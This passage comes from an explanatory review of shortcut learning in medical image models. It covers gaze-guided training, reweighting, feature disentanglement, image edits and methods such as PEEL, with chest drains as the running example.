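The last two columns show results on public collections that the models had not trained on. The task there was only to separate normal films from abnormal ones. All four panels helped on the first collection. On the second, none made a significant difference, and training on a single reader's gaze made the models significantly worse on average. The radiologist whose gaze had helped most at Emory ranked last of the eight on both outside collections, so a hospital could not have identified the best reader for outside films by testing on its own.

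The gains also depended on the type of network. With all eight readers, the five convolutional networks improved by 7.8 to 14.8 points. These networks are an older design that scans an image with small filters. One transformer was unchanged, and the other fell from 24.5 to 17.1 percent. The 2022 study had built its method on a transformer, but Kittisut and colleagues suspect that 80 source films are too few for such networks.

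Some of the improvement over the "no gaze" networks may have come from extra training, because those networks trained only their final layers, whereas every network with gaze retrained all its layers. Comparing panels with single readers avoids this problem, but a panel also supplies more darkened copies. The number of copies can't be the whole explanation, because the five radiologists supplied 68 percent more copies than the three trainees but helped slightly less. Retraining all the layers on copies darkened in random places would show how much the gaze itself contributed.

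GazeRIB did not test shortcuts directly either. Its closest test was on the outside collections, since a cue peculiar to Emory might not work elsewhere. But those films differ from Emory's in many other ways, and the results differed between the two collections.

### Shortcuts that guidance leaves in place

A chest drain often lies next to the trapped air, so a radiologist looking for a pneumothorax will probably look at the drain too, and the gaze map will mark it as relevant. Viviano and colleagues warn that none of the methods they tested is guaranteed to stop a model from using a misleading cue inside the marked area. Other misleading cues aren't confined to one area. Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital from most parts of a film, and the direction of the X-ray beam changes how the whole chest looks.

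Showing a model where to look also doesn't specify which feature it should use there. Two models could attend to the same patch of lung, with one using the edge of the collapsed lung and the other using the tube beside it, or fine detail that radiologists don't rely on. CoGaze provides a little more information by pairing each gaze with the radiologist's words. But if the radiologist says "pneumothorax" while looking at a patch that contains both the edge and the tube, the pairing doesn't show which one the word refers to.

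An attention map may not show which part of the image drives the answer. Each layer of a transformer mixes information between patches, so by the last layer a patch in the middle of the lung can carry information from a marker in the corner. The map would highlight the lung, and a penalty on the map would not detect the model's reliance on the marker. Measuring sensitivity to pixels can also miss this reliance, because it tests only tiny changes, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a confident model may hardly respond to them. Removing a marker could reverse a diagnosis even though brightening it slightly has no effect.

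A more reliable check is to cover part of the image and see what the model can still do. In *Mask of truth* (2024), a radiology trainee read films with the relevant area hidden and found only 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart on a film where only the lungs were hidden. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that their model relies on features that experts consider irrelevant. Such a feature could be a shortcut or a real sign that nobody has described, and attention guidance suppresses both.

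### Signs that readers overlook

A radiologist can miss a lung nodule by never looking at it (a search error) or by looking at it and dismissing it (a recognition error). Kittisut and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Harold Kundel and others that found both kinds in readers' eye movements.

The two errors have different effects on a model guided by gaze. If the reader never looked at the nodule, the darkened film hides it, so the model is trained on a film with no visible cancer even if a biopsy has correctly labelled it "cancer". If the reader looked at the nodule and dismissed it, the nodule stays visible and the model can still learn from the biopsy. Outlines drawn without the biopsy result reproduce both errors, because readers outline only what they recognise.

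Showing only the areas where a clinician looked can hide much of an image. When the eight GazeRIB readers worked without AI help, a single reading left 20.6 percent of the image visible on average, and combining one reading from each of them covered 45.1 percent. Much of the rest is probably shoulder and background, but it could also include a nodule in an awkward place.

### Softer guidance and larger panels

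One reply to this objection is that guidance doesn't have to be absolute. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty instead of deleting the marked pixels because experts' markings may be imprecise. CoGaze's reports had an F1 of 0.525 with graded gaze maps and 0.509 with all-or-nothing ones. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) followed up the gaze-guided transformer with *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency*, which hid patches only some of the time, at random, because people's eyes are sometimes drawn to things that don't help with the task.

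A soft penalty lets the model use an unviewed area if doing so improves the diagnosis enough, but shortcuts often improve it more than subtle signs do. Suppose learning a marker in the corner lowers the average diagnosis loss by 0.13, as learning the drain did in the earlier example, while learning a faint sign in an area that readers rarely view lowers it by 0.03. If using either one raises the map loss by 0.1, α must be above 1.3 to block the marker, but any value above 0.3 suppresses the sign, so no single weight in this example blocks the marker and keeps the sign.

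Panels of readers help when different readers overlook different places. If each reader independently has a 40 percent chance of looking at a nodule, the chance that at least one does is 78 percent with three readers and 98 percent with eight. If the nodule is somewhere they all tend to skip, and each has only a 5 percent chance of looking there, the figures are 14 and 34 percent. GazeRIB also makes a separate darkened copy for each reading instead of combining the readers' views. A larger panel therefore makes it more likely that some copies show the nodule, but on average only 5 percent of the copies still do.

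How much a model loses by copying these blind spots depends on where its labels come from. If the labels come from the same readers, most films with the overlooked nodule are already marked "no cancer", so hiding the nodule from the model removes little that it could have learned. If the labels come from biopsies, the model could have learned to find nodules that readers miss, and strong guidance may prevent that.

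## Why removing one shortcut can leave or strengthen another

Attention guidance directs a model to part of an image but doesn't specify which feature to ignore there. If someone can name the misleading cue, developers can correct for it directly. Several methods do this, and most of them help with the chest drain. But each method corrects only for named cues, and an X-ray usually contains others.

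### Correcting for a named cue

The simplest method is group reweighting. A developer could apply it to the 2,000 training films in the earlier chest drain example:

1. A clinician points out that a drain is a treatment, not a sign of the disease.
2. Someone records whether each film shows a drain.
3. The developer sorts the films into four groups by drain and disease. The groups with both or neither have 750 films each, and the other two have 250 each.
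4. The developer counts each film in the smaller groups three times in the loss, so that all four groups have equal weight.
5. The developer retrains the model and tests it on films without drains.

After step 4, drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax, so the drain-only rule is right half the time. In the earlier example, a lung appearance that doubles the odds of a pneumothorax got a score of 0.86 with a drain and 0.40 without. The best score is now 0.67 in both cases, so the model also flags the untreated patient. However, a quarter of the films now carry half the total weight.

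Last-layer retraining takes less computation because the developer freezes the layers that process the image and retrains only the final one, using a small set of films balanced across the four groups. This can work only if the frozen layers already encode the edge of the lung.

Kina and Petersen leave the network unchanged and correct its scores afterwards, a method they call prevalence calibration. In its simplest form, with half of all patients ill as the reference point, the correction is

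corrected odds = model's odds / odds of disease among training films with the same drain status

The film with a drain has odds of 6 to 1, and the training odds for films with drains are 3 to 1, so the corrected odds are 2 to 1. For the film without a drain, the odds are 2 to 3 and the training odds are 1 to 3, which again gives 2 to 1. Both films score 0.67, as they did with reweighting.

The researchers fitted a separate correction curve for each group. On films where the drain pointed to the wrong answer, the correction raised a standard network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must already have contained useful information about the lungs. Last-layer retraining reached only 0.45 on these films. Where the drain pointed to the right answer, the correction lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73 because the shortcut no longer helped.

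The two foundation models improved from 0.57 and 0.64 to 0.87 and 0.89 on the misleading films, but fell to 0.76 and 0.73 on the others. They then did better on the misleading films than on the others, which suggests that the correction went too far and made the models treat a drain as evidence against a pneumothorax. The method also requires a person or another program to record whether each new patient's film shows a drain.

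### Separating the cue from the disease

Feature separation changes what the network represents. The developer splits the network's internal features into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the cue, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. In an adversarial version, the developer trains a second classifier to predict the cue from the network's features, and trains the network to make those predictions fail.

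*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared these methods on detecting pleural effusion in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the misleading cue. In 95 percent of the training X-rays, effusion was paired with one sex and its absence with the other. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover sex from the features meant for the disease, where 50 percent is chance.

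| Training | AUC, sex unrelated to effusion | AUC, relationship reversed | Sex recovered from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Balanced groups | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Separation (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Balanced groups and separation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Balancing the groups produced nearly all of the improvement in AUC. Separation alone did little with this measure of dependence, but with one based on mutual information it worked as well as balancing. Even after balancing, a patient's sex could be partly recovered from the disease features. That does no harm as long as the final layer doesn't use this information, but a hospital that later retrained that layer on unbalanced data could bring the shortcut back.

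Adding separation helped more in a second test, which used retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the cue. When the relationship between the filter and the disease was reversed, the AUC was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with balancing, and 0.98 with balancing and separation together.

A clinician who names a cue doesn't need to know how to carry out any of this. In Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a clinician warned a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The training data had no drain labels, so the agent trained a drain detector on a small public dataset. It then used the detector's output to balance the groups and train adversarially.

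The AUC on films without drains rose in all five test collections, including from 0.701 to 0.898 in one from Nagoya. The share of the model's false alarms that came from films with drains fell from 40 percent to 19 percent, close to the 16 percent expected if drains had no influence. The finished model detected 68 percent of pneumothoraces without a drain but 55 percent of those with one. The instructions for users warn that the model is not validated for patients who already have a drain.

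### Editing the image

In an intervention, developers edit a suspected shortcut in an example without changing the correct label. For instance, enlarging the heart in an X-ray image should change neither the pneumonia label nor the model's pneumonia score. Developers can use such edits to test or retrain a model.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a short text request. A radiologist and a trainee checked 800 edited films between them. They judged 93 percent realistic, and for six of the eight findings they saw the requested finding in 89 to 99 percent of films. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, partly because the software added them less reliably. The check included no real films, so the two readers may have been too generous.

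When the researchers used software to add a finding to normal films, all four existing models they tested changed their scores for other findings. In one foundation model, adding a lung mass raised those scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these increases may have been correct, because the software often added more than the researchers requested. The heart looked enlarged in 92 percent of the films edited to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50 percent of those edited to show other findings.

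The researchers then trained a new model on both real and edited films. In internal tests, its AUC was 3 to 19 percent higher than that of a similar model trained only on real films. In external tests, it was 1 to 11 percent higher for five of the six findings.

But the retraining also created a new shortcut. Each edit targeted only one finding, so the model learned to lower its scores for the others when one was present. A patient with both pneumonia and an effusion might therefore score too low for pneumonia.

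### Two shortcuts at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this kind of problem after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up. They pasted pictures of cars onto backgrounds and added an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task was to tell city cars from country cars. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95 percent of the training pictures.

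The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when one or both cues were misleading. Some methods had labels for only the background, and others for both cues.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group reweighting, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labelled | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
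| Group reweighting, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining, both labelled | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Correcting only for the background made both methods more vulnerable to a misleading object. Correcting only for the object had the opposite effect.

A simplified version of the chest X-ray case shows why. Suppose half of the patients have a pneumothorax, and the model uses the edge of the collapsed lung, a chest drain and heart monitor leads as cues. A visible edge multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 4, a drain by 3 and leads by 6. The absence of a cue divides the odds by the same number. The cues are independent of each other both among patients with a pneumothorax and among those without one.

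The scores below are for patients with a pneumothorax that has a visible edge. "Suppressed" means the developer has edited or reweighted the training films so that the cue no longer predicts the disease.

| Other cues on the film | Ordinary training | Drain suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain and leads | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Drain only | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Leads only | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
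| Neither | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Suppressing the drain shortcut helps untreated patients both with and without leads, although the model still misses those without. But it also makes the model miss treated patients without leads, because the drain no longer offsets the missing leads, which now outweigh the visible edge. The leads still multiply the odds by 6, but their share of the total weight, measured in log-odds, rises from 42 to 56 percent.

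If two shortcuts overlap, suppressing one shifts its weight to the other. Suppose drains and leads always appear together in training and jointly multiply the odds by 6. A model that starts with no preference between them splits this factor equally, so each multiplies the odds by about 2.4. When the developer suppresses the drain, the leads take over the full factor of 6, because they still carry all the information the two had shared. The score for a patient with a visible edge, a drain and no leads falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The score for a patient with neither shortcut stays at 0.40, so suppressing the drain does not help that patient.

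### Why the data cannot name the shortcut

It would be convenient if an algorithm could find every shortcut in the training data by itself. Lin, Zhu and colleagues, in *ZIN* (2022), proved that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. Their example has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and cases pooled from two sources, which could be two hospitals. In the pooled data, A matches the label in 75 percent of cases and B in 85 percent. At least two explanations fit:

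| | A matches the label (hospital 1 / hospital 2) | B matches the label (hospital 1 / hospital 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A is the stable sign | 75% / 75% | 80% / 90% |
| B is the stable sign | 80% / 70% | 85% / 85% |

Both explanations produce exactly the same pooled data. For instance, both features match the label in 63.75 percent of cases under either explanation. Neither more patients nor a better network would therefore help tell the explanations apart. An algorithm that seems to find the stable feature must have a built-in preference that happens to suit the problem.

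The researchers showed this with coloured digits. One existing method, which infers groups from an ordinary model's mistakes, scored 67 percent on new images when the digit's shape was the stable feature, but 18 percent when the colour was.

Recording which hospital each case came from would show which feature in the example is the true sign, because only that feature would match the label at the same rate in every hospital. Lin and colleagues give two general conditions for such side information. The true sign must predict the label equally well in every group, however the information is used to group the cases, and for each shortcut there must be at least one grouping in which how well it predicts the label varies between groups.

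Hospital names might not meet the second condition for the chest drain. Doctors in most hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains, so the drain could look like a stable sign of it everywhere. A clinician knows that the drain is a consequence of the diagnosis, but the pooled films don't contain that information.

People also decide what the model is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the task determines which features are relevant. A chest drain is a shortcut for a model that diagnoses pneumothorax, but it is the right feature to use if the hospital wants to count treated patients.

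Guidance about other attributes can help even if nobody names the shortcut. In one test, the task was to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, with gender as the misleading cue. The researchers gave their method descriptions of other attributes, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. Accuracy in the worst test condition was 48 percent with one description, no better than ordinary training, and 67 percent with seven.

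### Partial coverage and faulty edits

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used a simple linear model to analyse what happens when edits cover only some shortcuts and some edits are faulty. The cues' weights add up, as the log-odds do in the chest X-ray example. In this model, covering another shortcut never lowers accuracy in the worst group, though it can in others. The model's answer for a group changes from right to wrong exactly when the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the right answer and the model's margin for that group was no larger than the shortcut's weight.

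Developers can leave some shortcuts in place as long as the true sign outweighs them combined. In the chest X-ray example, suppressing the leads alone would be enough, because the edge of the lung (a factor of 4) outweighs the drain (a factor of 3). Suppressing the drain alone would not be enough, because the leads (a factor of 6) outweigh the edge of the lung.

Faulty edits use up this advantage. Software might erase the edge of the lung along with the drain, and the program that checks the edits might still accept the film as "pneumothorax present". If *p* is how often the true sign matches the label, and *s* is the probability of disease implied by the remaining shortcuts when they all point to it, the share of faulty edits must stay below

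(*p* − *s*) / (2*p* − 1)

In the example, *p* is 0.8. If the edits suppress the leads but not the drain, *s* is 0.75 and the limit on faulty edits is 8 percent. If they suppress both, *s* is 0.5 and the limit is 50 percent. The limit rises as the edits cover more shortcuts.

The limit can disappear if the true sign and every uncovered shortcut always match the label in the training data. A single faulty edit can then cause a model that fits the data perfectly to ignore the true sign. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such edit reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero.

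Alavi turned the analysis into a method called PEEL, for propose, edit, evaluate and learn. It starts with a list of possible edits and measures how far each one moves the model's score, compared with harmless changes such as cropping. An audit then checks a random sample of the edits that move the score more than harmless changes do, and discards any type that too often damages the object itself. PEEL retrains the model on edited images and repeats the process until no edit moves the score more than a harmless change.

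PEEL measures changes in the score because a shortcut can affect the score without changing the answer. When a network had eight shortcuts to choose from, changing one rarely altered its answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted only changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight. In the same experiment, covering four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

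On bird photographs containing two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, PEEL raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5 to 98.2 percent. Covering only the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4 percent, but accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. If 5 percent of the edits were also faulty, worst-group accuracy dropped to 63.4 percent, lower than with no edits.

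PEEL's best results relied on exact edits, which were possible because the researchers had assembled the pictures from separate parts. When a version of the method proposed its own edits and an image generator made them, worst-group accuracy was only 78.9 percent. Across the bird and car datasets, only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted background edits changed the type of background. Nobody has tested PEEL on medical images, where exact edits would be much harder to make.

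### An AI agent that names the shortcut

A language model might be able to supply the missing knowledge. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,152 chest X-rays. Every X-ray with a pneumothorax showed a drain and no others did, so a model could match the labels equally well by using the drain or the lung.

The researchers broke down the internal activity of an X-ray foundation model into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of films. Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature highlighted and scored how likely it was to be something other than evidence of a pneumothorax. It picked out drains, as well as monitor leads, printed text and image borders. Finally, the researchers trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on the suspicious features.

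Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3 percent with ordinary training and 56.0 percent with training on balanced films. Several versions guided by the AI matched or exceeded the balanced result. However, 56 percent is little better than a coin toss, and each group had only 25 test patients.

The AI also had some help from its instructions, which mentioned medical equipment, and from drain labels, which the researchers had used to choose the training settings and to balance the films from which they calculated what to penalise. The result does not contradict the proof by Lin and colleagues, because the AI had outside information, having learned from human writing that a drain is a treatment. The AI could therefore save clinicians the work of listing known cues, but the experiment doesn't show that it can recognise a cue that nobody has described.

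### What clinicians can check

Clinicians can name treatments, equipment and marks that go with a disease, and they can inspect edited films for damage. But if a radiologist checks 50 edits and finds nothing wrong, almost 6 percent of all the edits could still be faulty. That would be acceptable in the chest X-ray example with the leads suppressed, where the limit is 8 percent. The limit was about 3 percent for the bird photographs with only the background covered, and a radiologist working to that limit would need to see about 100 edits without a fault.

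Clinicians can also insist on a test with untreated patients, which is the most direct check for reliance on the drain but can miss a second shortcut. After the developer in the example suppresses the drain, untreated patients with leads score 0.96. If most untreated patients in the test have leads, the model's results will look excellent even though it still misses patients without leads. A more thorough test needs films on which all the named cues are misleading, and these can be very rare. In the car pictures, both cues were misleading in only 0.25 percent of the training set.

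No list of cues is certain to be complete. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cardboard boxes in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, carry a watermark. Every model they tested relied on it to some extent, and adding a similar watermark to other pictures lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average. Unlike that watermark, the fine texture that identifies a scanner may be invisible to clinicians. Cooke and colleagues warn that their edited X-rays may also contain changes too subtle for human readers to notice.

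A statistical guarantee has the same gap. PEEL can calculate an upper limit on a model's error rate if the audit makes no mistakes and the checking program doesn't favour certain kinds of image. But the limit applies only to the types of edit that somebody proposed, one at a time. If nobody proposed editing the monitor leads, a model could pass and still depend on them.
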